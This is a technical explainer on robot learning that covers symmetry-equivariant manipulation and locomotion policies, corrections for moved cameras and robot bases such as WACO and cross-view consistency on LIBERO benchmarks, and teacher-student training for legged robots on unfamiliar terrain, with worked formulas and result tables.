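In the 2022 study, Wang and colleagues trained networks to judge how far three toy ducks had turned between two images, after distorting the images in ways that broke the rotational symmetry. Wherever the symmetry was extrinsic, the equivariant network beat an ordinary one, especially with little training data. The team then trained policies on five simulated manipulation tasks, with a camera looking from the side. The policies learned by trial and error, starting from 20 to 100 demonstrations, and the equivariant ones again did best. This is probably because an equivariant network that recognises a handle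 at one angle automatically recognises it at others, which helps even when a rotated image only roughly matches a rotated scene. The benefit shrank as the match got worse. When the team lowered the camera from directly overhead to 15° above the table, the equivariant policy's success fell, most sharply below 30°.

Extrinsic symmetry lowers performance when it keeps the network from using an easy clue. In another sorting test from the 2023 study, the left and right halves of the workspace had different shades of grey, so the mirrored scene never occurred. An ordinary network could tell left from right directly from the image and succeeded in 99.5% of trials. The mirror-equivariant network had to learn which side each of ten shades belonged to, and succeeded in only 71.5%. The study does not establish how to tell in advance whether an extrinsic symmetry will help.

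### Symmetric policies for robot arms

Many recent arm policies build on Diffusion Policy, which starts from a random motion and removes the noise in steps. *SAVLA* (2026) notes that this lets it represent several different ways of doing a task, whereas a policy trained to predict a single best motion would blend them. Diffusion Policy also avoids the problem of the two identical mugs in the previous section, because the random starting motion determines which mug the gripper reaches for.

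Equivariant Diffusion Policy, a 2024 version of Diffusion Policy, builds in symmetry under rotations about the vertical axis in steps of 45°. If the scene and the random starting motion both turn by one of these steps, the finished motion turns by the same angle. Its developers tested it on 12 simulated tasks, using either ordinary camera images or a three-dimensional grid built from four depth cameras. The table gives average success rates in per cent by number of demonstrations per task.

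| Policy | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, images | 42.0 | 57.8 | 71.4 |
| Equivariant, images | 53.7 | 68.5 | 79.7 |
| Equivariant, 3D grid | 63.9 | 72.6 | 77.9 |

The two image policies are the fairest comparison because they use the same cameras. The equivariant one needs about 300 demonstrations to match the ordinary one trained on 1,000, estimated by interpolating between the columns. Its lead shrinks from 11.7 points to 8.3 as the data grow, but the share of the ordinary policy's failures that it avoids rises from 20% to 29%, so these results don't show that the benefit disappears with more data. The grid version's lead shrinks by both measures, but its extra cameras make the cause unclear. All the figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best of 50 evaluations made during training.

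The developers also tested the grid version of the equivariant policy on a real arm against an ordinary policy with the same 3D input and about as many parameters. Across six tasks, with 20 to 60 demonstrations each, the equivariant policy succeeded in 108 of 120 trials and the ordinary one in 22. The tasks included opening an oven, sweeping up rubbish and baking a bagel. All four failures at the bagel task happened because the arm reached its joint limits, which the built-in symmetry doesn't account for.

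Much of the benefit is available without a fully equivariant network. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy*, express each target pose relative to the gripper's current pose. If T is the gripper's pose and A is the relative target, the absolute target is TA. If the gripper and everything around it move by g, a camera on the wrist still records the same image. A policy that used only that image would output the same A, so the new target would be gTA, the old one moved by g. The symmetry is only approximate in their system because the policy also receives T as an input, and its output may depend on T.

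With a wrist camera and 100 demonstrations per task, switching to relative targets raised average success on the same 12 tasks from 40.8% to 46.7%. Adding an equivariant image network raised it further, to 55.8%. Using an ordinary image network pretrained on photographs instead raised it to 57.3%, and averaging that network over eight rotations brought it to 61.4%. Pretraining alone did slightly better than symmetry alone, and symmetry added less once the network was pretrained. The best version took about twice as long to train as the original Diffusion Policy.

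A third way of writing the actions, as a chain of small steps each relative to the last, has the same symmetry as relative targets but scored only 37.9%, below the original absolute targets. The right symmetry evidently doesn't make up for actions that are hard to predict.

Augmentation also remains competitive. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) used two demonstrations per task and matched the best published results obtained with 80 demonstrations. It beat an existing equivariant method by about 25 to 45 points on three simulated tasks.

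Nearly all of this evidence is about small datasets. None of these comparisons deliberately changed the camera position, lighting or robot after training. *EquiBot* (Yang et al., 2024) comes closer to testing changed conditions. Its policy is equivariant to scaling as well as rotation and translation, and the paper reports that it handled new objects and scenes after five minutes of human demonstrations per task. But in the tilted simulated scenes described above, EquiBot averaged no more than 2% success at any tilt, so its success depends heavily on the task.

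### Symmetry in legged robots

A walking robot's symmetry can come from its body. *Morphological Symmetries in Robotics* (Ordoñez Apraez, Turrisi and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated limbs and evenly distributed mass let a robot imitate a reflection by swapping the roles of its legs. The best recovery from a stumble on the right foot is then the mirror image of the best recovery from a stumble on the left. The four-legged Mini Cheetah has eight equivalent versions of every state, from combinations of left–right, front–back and up–down reflections, so one recorded motion yields eight.

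Not all of these symmetries are useful to a robot standing on the ground, since an up–down reflection would also have to reverse gravity. *Morphological-Symmetry-Equivariant Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network for Robotic Dynamics Learning* (2024) builds in four symmetries for the Mini Cheetah and only two for another quadruped, the A1. Ordoñez Apraez and colleagues argue that such symmetries are reliable because a robot's body stays the same whatever its task or surroundings. That is true of the design, but uneven wear or a load on one side can break the symmetry of a particular machine. An earlier paper on the same idea, *On discrete symmetries of robotics systems* (2023), lists the assumption of exact symmetry as a limitation.

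The task has to be symmetric as well as the body. In *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2024) give three conditions that together guarantee an optimal policy that is equivariant: mirrored actions in mirrored states must lead to mirrored results, mirrored starting states must be equally likely, and mirrored behaviour must earn the same reward. Rewarding a robot only for pressing a button with its right front foot would break the third condition.

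Su and colleagues compared an ordinary network, the same network trained on mirrored copies of its experience, and a strictly equivariant network. They tested each network on four simulated tasks, two that involved handling objects and two that required a quadruped to walk on its hind legs. One task was to push open doors that could swing either way. The robots learned by trial and error, without demonstrations. The strictly equivariant network consistently learned fastest and performed best, while the ordinary one developed a lopsided gait and turned better in one direction than the other.

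Mirrored data may have done less well because of the learning algorithm, PPO, which learns from actions that the current policy would take. Unless that policy is already close to symmetric, it may hardly ever take the mirrored actions. Su and colleagues reduced the problem by starting from a nearly symmetric policy and weighting original and mirrored samples equally in every update, but their strict network avoids it altogether.

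Strict symmetry also causes the two-mug problem here, because a robot standing perfectly straight can't choose which foot to lift first. Su and colleagues solve it by adding a clock signal that marks the phase of the gait and changes under reflection.

They also ran policies on real robots without further training, and report that both symmetric versions were more robust than the ordinary one. This tests the policies under shifted conditions, because real motors and floors differ from simulated ones. But the policies had trained with domain randomization, so symmetry alone doesn't explain their success. Researchers have since applied the same approach to humanoids, in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025), and to wheeled or walking robots with two arms, in *Morphologically Equivariant Flow Matching for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*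 (2026).

### Letting the network break the rule

When a symmetry is only roughly right, designers can encourage it without enforcing it, so that f(gx) is close to g f(x) but not necessarily equal. One method adds a penalty to the training objective:

task error + λ × average of |f(gx) − g f(x)|².

A larger penalty weight λ enforces the symmetry more strictly. *EquiBim* trains two-armed robots with a penalty of this kind, which works with an existing policy network. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) cites earlier research in which a penalty often beat mirrored data and matched special architectures. But Su and colleagues warn that the penalty needs delicate tuning.

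Another method adds an unconstrained correction r(x) to an equivariant network e(x), giving f(x) = e(x) + r(x), and penalises the size of r. The policy learns to relax the symmetry where the data require it. Suppose a worn left motor needs a command of 22 units where the right one needs 20. The equivariant part can output 21 for both, and the correction adds 1 on the left and subtracts 1 on the right.

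This flexibility weakens the guarantee by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose the design limits r to a size of at most ε for every input, and g is a rotation or reflection. Then

|f(gx) − g f(x)| = |r(gx) − g r(x)| ≤ 2ε.

If the true symmetry is exact, the policy's error can therefore be up to 2ε larger on a transformed input than on the original. The correction can remove a mismatch of at most 2ε, so the motors above need an ε of 1. For gloves, the correction must be large enough to reverse the decision, which leaves little of the symmetry.

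If only a training penalty keeps r small, nothing limits r on inputs unlike the training data. The policy may still learn faster, but it loses the guarantee for unfamiliar conditions, which was the main reason to prefer built-in symmetry to augmentation.

### Testing a symmetry on recorded data

An engineer can check most of this with existing recordings from the robot. The first step is to write down how the transformation changes every sensor reading and command. A left–right mirror swaps the left and right joints and reverses the sign of some angles. Applying the mirror twice should return the original numbers. If it doesn't, the signs or the swaps contain a mistake.

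The engineer next checks whether the robot's body has the symmetry. To do this, the engineer finds moments when the robot was in nearly mirrored states and received nearly mirrored commands, then compares what happened next. Some difference is normal, so the engineer also compares pairs of similar moments on the same side as a baseline. If mirrored pairs differ more than these do, the robot's motors or weight distribution are probably uneven.

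The task needs a similar check. Suppose a log contains 2,000 decisions, and 1,400 of them form 700 mirrored pairs. If the correct actions in 70 of those pairs are not mirror images of each other, a mirror-equivariant policy must get at least 70 of the 2,000 decisions (3.5%) wrong. The engineer can compare that with the policy's current failure rate. The 600 decisions without a partner are extrinsic as far as the log shows, so the engineer can't tell from it whether the symmetry is right for them. Matching works better on object positions and joint angles than on raw images, which almost never repeat.

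Logged actions can conflict with the symmetry even when the task itself is symmetric. For example, a right-handed operator may always reach around an obstacle on the same side, although either side would work. Running the mirrored action on the robot or in a simulator shows whether it also succeeds.

Another easy test is to train an ordinary policy with and without transformed copies of the training data, then compare the two versions on untransformed validation data. In the 2022 duck experiment, adding rotated copies nearly closed the gap between the ordinary network and the equivariant one when the symmetry was extrinsic, but lowered accuracy when the symmetry was incorrect. If adding transformed copies makes a policy worse, building the same symmetry into its architecture is unlikely to help.

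Logged data can test the symmetry only under the conditions in which it was recorded. A quadruped may pass every test on a level floor but lose its left–right symmetry on a sideways slope, where the downhill legs carry more weight. On a slope, mirroring the robot's state mirrors the correct action only if the slope is mirrored too, so the policy needs the slope, or the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body, as an input.

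## Handling a moved camera or robot base

An external camera shows where a mug is in an image, but reaching the mug requires its position relative to the arm's base. The camera's extrinsics, its position and orientation relative to that base, relate the two positions. If the arm is bolted down and the camera stays on a fixed tripod, the extrinsics are the same in every demonstration, so a policy can learn a direct mapping from image positions to table positions with those extrinsics built in.

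A small movement is enough to make that mapping wrong. Li and colleagues calculate that turning the camera by 5° shifts a target by 21 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. They also cite earlier work in which shifting the robot's base by about 3 cm halved a policy's success rate.

### The same view of the arm, a different reach

Let E be the transform from the camera's coordinates to the base's coordinates, and E₀ its value during the demonstrations. If the camera has since moved by C and the base by B, then

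E = B⁻¹ E₀ C.

Each of these symbols combines a rotation and a shift. In one dimension only the shifts remain, so the formula becomes e = e₀ + c − b.

In this example, a ruler is fixed along the edge of the tabletop. During the demonstrations, the arm's base is at 0 cm, a mug is at 40 cm and the camera is at 100 cm, so e₀ is 100. The table shows what happens if either the camera moves 5 cm right or the base moves 5 cm left. Positions in the image are in centimetres from the camera, and are negative to its left.

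| | Base in image | Mug in image | Correct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | −100 | −60 | 40 |
| Camera moved | −105 | −65 | 40 |
| Base moved | −105 | −60 | 45 |

Moving either the camera or the base makes e equal to 105, so the arm looks the same in both cases, but the mug is 40 cm away in one and 45 cm away in the other. The robot can't tell which one moved from a view of the arm alone. It can tell from a mark on the table, because the mark's place in the image changes only if the camera moves. The mug is less reliable, since somebody may have moved it.

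A controller that applied the formula exactly would work the same way whether the camera or the base had moved. Adding e to the mug's position in the image gives the right reach in both cases, 105 − 65 = 40 and 105 − 60 = 45. Learned policies are less flexible because they have also learned where the table and other fixed objects usually appear.

Li and colleagues tested this on their UR5e with two corrections that used only the arm. The first treated every change as a camera movement. With it, the policy succeeded in 25% of trials after a base shift, about the same as the 27.5% without correction. The second treated every change as a base movement. With it, the policy succeeded in 30% of trials after a camera shift, compared with 47.5% without correction. These figures come from the toaster task and a task with a wire shelf. The toaster and shelf stood in the same place in every demonstration,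 so the first correction probably failed because it made them appear where the policy had never seen them.

### Two reference points

The full system, WACO, uses both the arm and the table. It maps each input to a standard frame before passing it to the policy, then maps the action back, a process called canonicalization. At the start of each episode, WACO estimates C and B from one image with depth. It then gives the policy a view of the scene roughly as it looked from the original positions.

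An engineer first has to measure E₀ and take a depth image of the empty table. After that, the estimate proceeds as follows:

1. The joint angles and the shape of the arm determine where each part of it is relative to the base. WACO places 4,000 points on the surface of a model arm and searches for the camera position at which the visible ones match the measured depth. This gives E.
2. WACO matches features of the table to the image of the empty table, ignoring the arm. This gives C.
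3. Rearranging the formula gives the base's movement, B = E₀ C E⁻¹. When the base moves in the ruler example, this is 100 + 0 − 105 = −5 cm.
4. A base on the floor can slide or turn, but it can't rise or tilt. If B includes more than 2 cm of height or 2° of tilt, one of the measurements must be wrong, and WACO runs the episode without any correction.

In the first step, a model arm lying flat on the table also fits many of the measured points, so WACO rejects positions where the camera would have to see through the arm.

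WACO then uses C to redraw the outside camera's image and B to convert the arm's readings. Suppose the base has moved 5 cm to the left and the gripper is 10 cm to the right of the base's new position. In the old base's coordinates, the gripper is at 5 cm and the mug at 40 cm. The policy receives the reading of 5 cm and commands a movement of 35 cm, which takes the gripper to the mug, 45 cm from the moved base. If the base has also turned, WACO rotates each movement to match. It also returns the gripper to where the demonstrations began.

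A redrawn image has gaps where the camera can no longer see, and a 10° turn loses about a fifth of the frame. To prepare the policy for these gaps, Li and colleagues fine-tune it on similarly damaged images. They redraw about half of the training images from a random virtual viewpoint and then back to the original one, with small errors. The policy's architecture stays the same, so all of WACO's geometric structure is outside the network.

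### What the correction achieved

No existing benchmark moved the base of a robot that works from ordinary images, so the team built LIBERO-PoseShift. It applies three levels of camera shift, base shift or both to 20 LIBERO tasks. At the strongest level, the camera moves up to 10 cm and turns up to 10° about each axis, and the base moves up to 10 cm and turns up to 15°.

Averaged over all the shifts, ordinary fine-tuning of π0.5 gave 74.0% success and WACO gave 87.2%. The improvement was 5.8 points at the mildest level of shift and 25.0 at the strongest. A version that received the true positions, which WACO has to estimate, reached 88.7%, so WACO achieved 90% of that version's gain. On the real UR5e, WACO raised average success under shifts from 43.3% to 80.0%. The version with true positions reached 85.4%, so WACO achieved 87% of its gain.

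Each method had 240 trials on the real arm, so chance can't explain a difference of that size. However, the real base shift was always the same 10 cm displacement with no turn. Turning matters because a 1° error in the base's direction puts the gripper's estimated position off by about 1 cm at normal reach. The evidence for robots that dock at an angle comes mainly from simulation, where WACO succeeded in 86.5% of trials under the largest base shifts.

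Only part of the gain comes from geometry. The next table separates the effect of training on damaged images from the effect of the run-time corrections. It gives success rates in per cent at the strongest level, with 200 trials per figure.

| What moved | Neither | Damaged images only | Corrections only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 67.5 | 80.0 | 73.5 | 84.5 |
| Base | 63.0 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
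| Camera and base | 44.5 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 79.0 |

For camera shifts, the training images helped at least as much as the corrections. For base shifts, nearly all the improvement came from the corrections, and the extra training added no further improvement. This makes sense because a policy can learn to handle a moved camera, but not a moved base, from altered images paired with the old actions.

LIBERO's usual coordinates hide much of the damage from a base shift because they describe the gripper's position and movements in a world frame fixed to the room. A mug has the same coordinates in that frame wherever the robot's base stands, so a simulated robot that has moved still receives correct coordinates. A real arm measures from its own base, so the mug's coordinates change when the base moves. When Li and colleagues tested the public π0.5 model under the largest base shifts, it lost 22.0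 points when positions were measured from the base but only 10.5 when they were measured in the world frame. A test of base shifts in ordinary LIBERO coordinates could therefore miss about half of the loss on a real arm.

### Costs and wrong estimates

WACO needs an outside camera that measures depth, mostly for the estimate. Redrawing the image depends less on depth, since treating the scene as a flat plane lowered average success by only 0.8 points. Calibration also takes some work. The team fixed a patterned board to the gripper, moved the arm through 20 poses, and then took the image of the empty table. Computation is a smaller burden, at about 0.8 seconds per episode for the estimate and 11 milliseconds for each redrawn image.

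Wrong estimates are the more serious problem. Over 240 simulated starts, 41 estimates were off by more than 2 cm or 1.5°. The consistency check stopped 23 of them and let 18 through, and it also rejected nine accurate ones. Ten of the 18 it missed were shifted 11 to 16 cm along a bare table. A bare table looks much the same after such a shift, and the shift adds no height or tilt for the check to detect. Surface patterns give the matching more detail to use, but a repeating pattern can shift the estimate by a whole repeat.

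The check is still worth having. When a box hid about a third of the background on the real robot, WACO succeeded in 72.5% of trials with the check and 40% without it. The check accepted 91.7% of estimates on that robot, and the typical error was 3.8 mm in the base's position and 0.4° in its orientation.

WACO makes its estimate at the start of an episode, so it would not detect a later knock to the tripod. Preventing the failures that LIBERO-MAX found when the camera moved partway through a task would require repeated estimates, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

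### Training on many views

If only the camera moves, engineers can avoid run-time estimation by training on many viewpoints. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* measures how much the added views help on their own and how much a consistency constraint adds. The researchers rendered 338,575 pairs of images in a simulator, each pair showing the same moment from the usual camera and a displaced one. They blanked out the wrist camera throughout, so the policies had to rely on the outside view.

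π0.5 succeeded in 16.8% of the LIBERO-Plus camera tests when trained only on the usual view. Training on the pairs raised this to 79.8%, and adding the constraint raised it to 87.2%. The two higher figures are averages over three training runs. The worst run with the constraint beat the best run without it by 6.2 points, which is much stronger evidence than a comparison of single runs.

π0.5 starts from a random motion and adjusts it in steps. The constraint penalises differences between the adjustments it predicts from the two views. Let v₁ and v₂ be those predictions, m their average and u the correct adjustment. The ordinary training error is then

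½(|v₁ − u|² + |v₂ − u|²) = |m − u|² + ¼|v₁ − v₂|².

The last term means that ordinary training already penalises disagreement between the views. The constraint adds λ|v₁ − v₂|², which increases the weight on disagreement without changing the correct answer. With the paper's settings, the weight is about 2.8 times as large as in ordinary training.

The two images must show the same moment. When the researchers applied the constraint to images of different moments, success fell to 25.8%. Most existing robot recordings come from one camera, so they can't supply suitable pairs. On a real robot, the team used three synchronised cameras, then tested the policy from three new camera positions. The constraint raised success from 48 to 67 of 90 trials.

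In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), from the same Tsinghua University group, tested how far the benefit extends. They trained a policy that predicts future images as well as actions. The training cameras orbited the scene by up to 62°, except for a gap between 20° and 30°. The constraint didn't help in the gap. Beyond the training range, between 62° and 75°, it raised success from 63.8% to 76.0%, and by 15.5 percentage points in a second training run.

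That average combines very different results across tasks. In the first run, the constraint raised success at the widest angles by 40.8 points on tasks about spatial arrangement but lowered it by 11.6 points on tasks that vary the object. Both studies also trained with the camera raised by 8° and tested at 15°. The constraint helped in both of Huang and colleagues' runs but hurt in both runs of the earlier study, so using it doesn't remove the need to test at the height where the camera will be.

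Huang and colleagues also show that the constraint should apply only to some of the policy's outputs. When the camera moves, the action should stay the same, but the predicted image should change with the view. Applying the constraint to the images as well would shrink the difference between the two predicted views to 1/(1 + 4λ) of its correct size. With λ = 2, that is about 0.111, and a small test network produced 0.116. A larger model with the same mistake predicted blurred mixtures of the two views.

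### Camera rays and local action frames

Engineers can also give the network the camera's position and orientation by supplying a camera ray for each pixel, which is the line in space that runs from the camera through that pixel. Expressed in the base's coordinates, the rays encode where the camera is relative to the base, which a policy trained from one tripod would otherwise memorise. But Li and colleagues point out that with only one training camera the rays never vary, so the network can't learn to use them. After a knock, the true rays are also unknown until somebody recalibrates the camera. Ray inputs therefore make most sense with demonstrations from several calibrated cameras and a reliable way to update each camera's measured position and orientation.

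A local action frame changes the policy's output instead. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, the network predicts a rotation R from its observations, chooses a movement d in the rotated frame and outputs Rd. It builds each d from a small set of shared movement patterns. It can then pull drawers that face different ways by using the same d with a different R. In the learned frames, the demonstrated actions varied along about half as many independent directions as in the world frame.

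On LIBERO-Plus, this system scored 66.0% from new starting poses, where the best rival scored 50.3%, and 69.7% under camera changes, where the best rival scored 66.4%. The paper describes these as its largest improvements. That is true for starting poses, but the 3.3-point gain under camera changes was smaller than the 10.4-point gain under new lighting. The small gain is not surprising, because the network predicts R from the same displaced image and receives no separate information about the camera's position. The frame is therefore not guaranteed to be right after the camera moves.

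### Comparing the camera scores

Large pretrained models are a useful baseline because their training includes many robots and scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists LIBERO-Plus results for several of them, including π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video generator. The table shows their success rates on the camera tests, in per cent, alongside those of the approaches above.

| System | Views in its LIBERO training | Extra help in use | Score |
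|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, tested by Li and colleagues | Usual camera | None | 62.5 |
| π0.5, as listed in *ΔWAM* | Usual camera | None | 75.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | Usual camera | None | 75.8 |
| Local action frames | Usual camera | None | 69.7 |
| π0.5 on rendered pairs, no wrist camera | Many | None | 79.8 |
| The same with the consistency constraint | Many | None | 87.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | Over 20,000 varied trajectories | None | 92.8 |
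| π0.5 with WACO's corrections only | Usual camera | Depth, calibration, scan of the scene | 89.4 |
| Full WACO | Usual camera, with redrawn images | Depth, calibration, scan of the scene | 93.7 |

The two π0.5 scores differ by 12.9 points, so fine-tuning and test procedure can affect a score more than the choice between two methods does. The most informative comparisons keep the model and the test the same. In such comparisons, WACO's corrections raised the public π0.5 model's score by 26.9 points, and the consistency constraint raised the score by 7.4 points over training on the same pairs without it.

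The two highest scores are effectively tied, since WACO averaged 92.4% over three evaluations. Both systems had information about the test conditions. OpenVLA-OFT had trained on the same kind of camera changes as in the test. WACO had a depth image of each empty scene from the usual camera, which it used to fill in parts of the image that the displaced camera couldn't see. It also had a scan of each scene from twelve other viewpoints, which helped it estimate how far the camera had moved. Varied data and explicit geometry therefore seem about equally effective for a camera that moves within a known range. Someone with a good simulator may find varied data easier to generate, while someone with a depth camera and few demonstrations may prefer explicit geometry.

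Wrist cameras, which LIBERO-Plus never moves, also make the table harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues tested how much the released Cosmos Policy depended on its wrist camera. It normally succeeded in 80.5% of the camera tests. Success fell to 66.6% with the outside camera blacked out and to 0.2% with the wrist camera blacked out. A version trained without the wrist camera scored 93.2% on ordinary tasks but only 26.0% on the camera tests.

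### Structure for a different change

The model in *ΔWAM* learns to predict how the scene will change, and its training puts extra weight on changes that depend on the robot's actions. This structure was not designed to handle new viewpoints. The model scored 96.4% with noisy images and 96.2% from new starting poses, but only 60.9% with a moved camera. On a benchmark for two-armed robots, it scored 19.1% with a moved camera, compared with 30.4% for Fast-WAM, the design it extends, and 45.6% for π0.5.

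*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2026) reports an even sharper contrast. Its model, w²VLA, receives the target object and the skill separately, the object as a heat map of its location in the image and the skill as a short phrase. This separation worked well for its intended purpose of recombining skills and objects. After demonstrations of rotating a carrot and moving a banana, for example, the robot could rotate the banana. Across four such pairs of skills, w²VLA scored 91.7% on the new combinations, while π0.5 scored 38.2% and usually repeated the skill demonstrated with that object.

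On LIBERO-Plus, w²VLA scored 88.6% on both unchanged tasks and tasks with reworded instructions, and 88.1% with sensor noise. When the camera moved, its score fell to 9.8%. The heat map still marked the right place in the image, but the policy had learned which motion went with each place for only one camera position. OTTER, a model of similar size without this separation, fell much less, from 77.2% to 49.1%. This suggests that w²VLA's structure made it more sensitive to camera movement, probably by making the policy depend more on image positions.

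The good scores also come with two caveats. A separate planner converts each reworded instruction into the same command before the policy receives it. The heat maps in this test came from the simulator's record of object positions, so image noise couldn't affect them. Tsagkas and colleagues used that record because some LIBERO objects don't look like their names, such as a plain blue box that stands for cream cheese.

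They suggest converting the heat map into 3D positions relative to the robot's base, so that a marked object would have the same coordinates from any camera. They haven't tested this. Like WACO, it would require depth sensing and up-to-date camera extrinsics.

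## Handling unfamiliar terrain

A walking robot often meets ground that looks familiar but responds differently to the same step. A wet rock can look much like a dry one, and deep snow can look as solid as the path beneath it. This is the reverse of moving a robot's camera, which changes the image but not the physics of the task.

The ground's friction, softness and height matter most. Friction limits how hard a foot can push sideways before it slips. The limit is μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing the foot down. When N is 200 newtons, the limit is 140 newtons if μ is 0.7 but 40 newtons if μ is 0.2. Softness determines how far the foot sinks before the ground supports it. Height determines when the foot lands and whether it catches on an edge first.

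Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* that cameras and laser scanners can't reliably measure friction or softness. Snow, water and plants can also hide the ground's height, and loose stones may shift under the robot's feet before the sensors detect the change.

The robot can, however, sense these properties through its own body. Sensors in the joints measure their angles and speeds, and an inertial sensor measures how the body tilts and turns. If a foot hits an unseen step, the leg stops short of the position the policy commanded, and if a foot slips, it travels too far. As with other changes in dynamics, a single reading isn't enough to identify the cause, since a leg may lag because it has hit something or because mud is holding it.

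### Why random terrain makes a robot cautious

Domain randomization is the usual way to prepare a robot for ground it can't see. Lee and colleagues trained a robot by trial and error on simulated hills, steps 5 to 30 cm high, and staircases with risers of 2 to 20 cm. They drew friction coefficients from a distribution centred on 0.7, or 0.3 for slippery hills.

If the policy can't tell which kind of ground it is on, a wide range makes it timid. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points on firm ground but loses 30 on ice, where the robot falls, and a slow gait earns 6 on either. If p is the share of ice in training, the fast gait is better only when

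10(1 − p) − 30p > 6,

which means that p is below 10%. An engineer who raises the share of ice to 20% makes the slow gait the best choice everywhere, with an average of 6 points. A policy that recognised the surface could use the fast gait on firm ground and the slow one on ice, and would average 9.2.

Simulation results show a similar loss. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compared several policies for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. The policies were trained under the same randomized conditions but had different information about friction, load and motor strength. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 1,000 trials of each.

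| What the policy knows about hidden conditions | Success (%) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4 | 1.13 |
| Estimates of the physical values | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| An estimated summary of their effects (RMA) | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| The true values, in summary form | 76.2 | 1.35 |

The last row is a true-value check of the kind described earlier. Giving policies the true values of the hidden conditions raised success by 13.8 points, and RMA achieved 80% of that gain by estimating them. Policies with the true values still failed in about 24% of trials, so those failures had other causes.

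Estimating the physical values directly was worse than ignoring them. One reason may be that the robot can't always tell different causes apart. For example, a heavier load and a weaker motor can both make a leg sag. If the same correction works for both, the robot doesn't need to know which one it is facing, so RMA estimates a summary that encodes how the behaviour should change.

These tests went only slightly beyond the training range. Friction coefficients reached 6.0, compared with a maximum of 4.5 in training, and loads reached 7 kg, compared with 6 kg. The results are good evidence that a robot can adapt within or near a familiar range, but weak evidence about very different ground.

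### The teacher and the student

To obtain these estimates, engineers train two policies in a simulator. A teacher policy receives everything the simulator knows about the ground and learns to walk by trial and error. A student policy then learns to imitate it using only sensors that the real robot has. In Lee and colleagues' version, the training proceeds as follows:

1. The teacher receives the robot's own readings o and the hidden quantities x, such as friction, contact forces and the height of the ground around each foot. It compresses x into a short list of numbers l* and chooses an action a*.
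2. The student receives o and a record of the last two seconds. It produces its own list l and action a.
3. Training reduces |a* − a|² + |l* − l|², so the student learns both what the teacher does and what the teacher knows about the ground.
4. The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, while the teacher supplies the right answer for each situation the student gets into. The student therefore learns to recover from its own stumbles, many of which the teacher would never have made.

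Engineers then install the student on the real robot without further training. The teacher stays in the simulator, because no real sensor supplies x.

In principle, the student could have learned everything it uses at run time without a teacher. But when Lee and colleagues trained a student directly, with 0.4 seconds of memory, it didn't even learn to balance. The same network learned to walk once it had a teacher. The teacher is thus a form of structure that makes training easier without adding anything to the finished network.

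RMA, by contrast, keeps the teacher's walking network and replaces only the input that a real robot lacks. The teacher compresses 17 numbers describing the load, motor strength, friction and ground height into eight. A separate network estimates those eight from the last half-second of movement. It runs ten times a second while the walking network runs a hundred times a second, which suits the A1's small computer. Kumar and colleagues report that a single network with the whole history as input produced unnatural gaits and performed poorly, but they give no figures.

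### What the robots managed outdoors

Lee and colleagues' policy controlled ANYmal, a four-legged research robot, without using cameras. The robot crossed mud, snow, rubble, streams and undergrowth, although the policy was trained in a simulator with only rigid ground. It averaged 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, while a conventional controller averaged 0.20 m/s on both. The team recorded no speed for the conventional controller in thick vegetation, where it often fell. In a round of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, the learned policy controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

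What the student had inferred helps explain its transfer to undergrowth. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the hidden quantities from the student's internal numbers. In thick vegetation, this network reconstructed a force opposing the robot's motion. Training had included random pushes, so the effect of the plants on the robot's body was partly familiar even though the plants were new. Whether terrain is outside the training range therefore depends more on the forces and movements it causes than on its name.

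The friction estimate reconstructed by the same method fell as soon as a foot slipped on a wet whiteboard, and rose again about two seconds after the robot reached normal ground. That delay matches the length of the student's memory. Such reconstructions show that the network contains the information, but not how much the policy relies on it.

Kumar and colleagues' A1 robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 90% of its runs over oily plastic, 80% on a pile of cement or pebbles, and 70% going down steps on a hiking trail, although its training included no stairs. The indoor tests used only five trials each, so an 80% success rate at stepping down 15 cm is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 96%.

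Both robots had to touch an obstacle before they could react to it. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a map of ground heights, built from depth cameras or laser scanners, so that ANYmal could prepare for obstacles before touching them. The robot then completed a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland without falling, stopping only for new batteries and to have a shoe reattached. The loop took 78 minutes, two more than a hiking planner suggests for a person.

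In ten trials at each height, the new policy reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the success rate of Lee and colleagues' policy had already dropped at 20 cm. Under the new policy, the robot raised its legs and leaned forward before touching the step, so its ability to see the step probably explains much of the difference.

The reported gains in speed are weaker evidence for vision. On flat ground, the new policy walked at 1.2 m/s and turned at 3 radians per second, while the older one reached 0.6 m/s and 0.6 radians per second. But the older policy's training gave no extra reward for exceeding those speeds. The two policies also differed in their training terrain and learning algorithm.

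### What the ablations separate

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Lee and colleagues did this for memory, training five policies with different random seeds at each memory length. All the networks had about 160,000 parameters, so size can't explain the results. Lengthening the memory from 0.02 to 2 seconds made little difference on smooth slopes but greatly improved success on steps. Policies with short memories often failed when the hind legs reached the step. By then, their memory no longer included the front feet hitting it. With the longest memory, the robot also drifted 35.5% less when something pushed it sideways.

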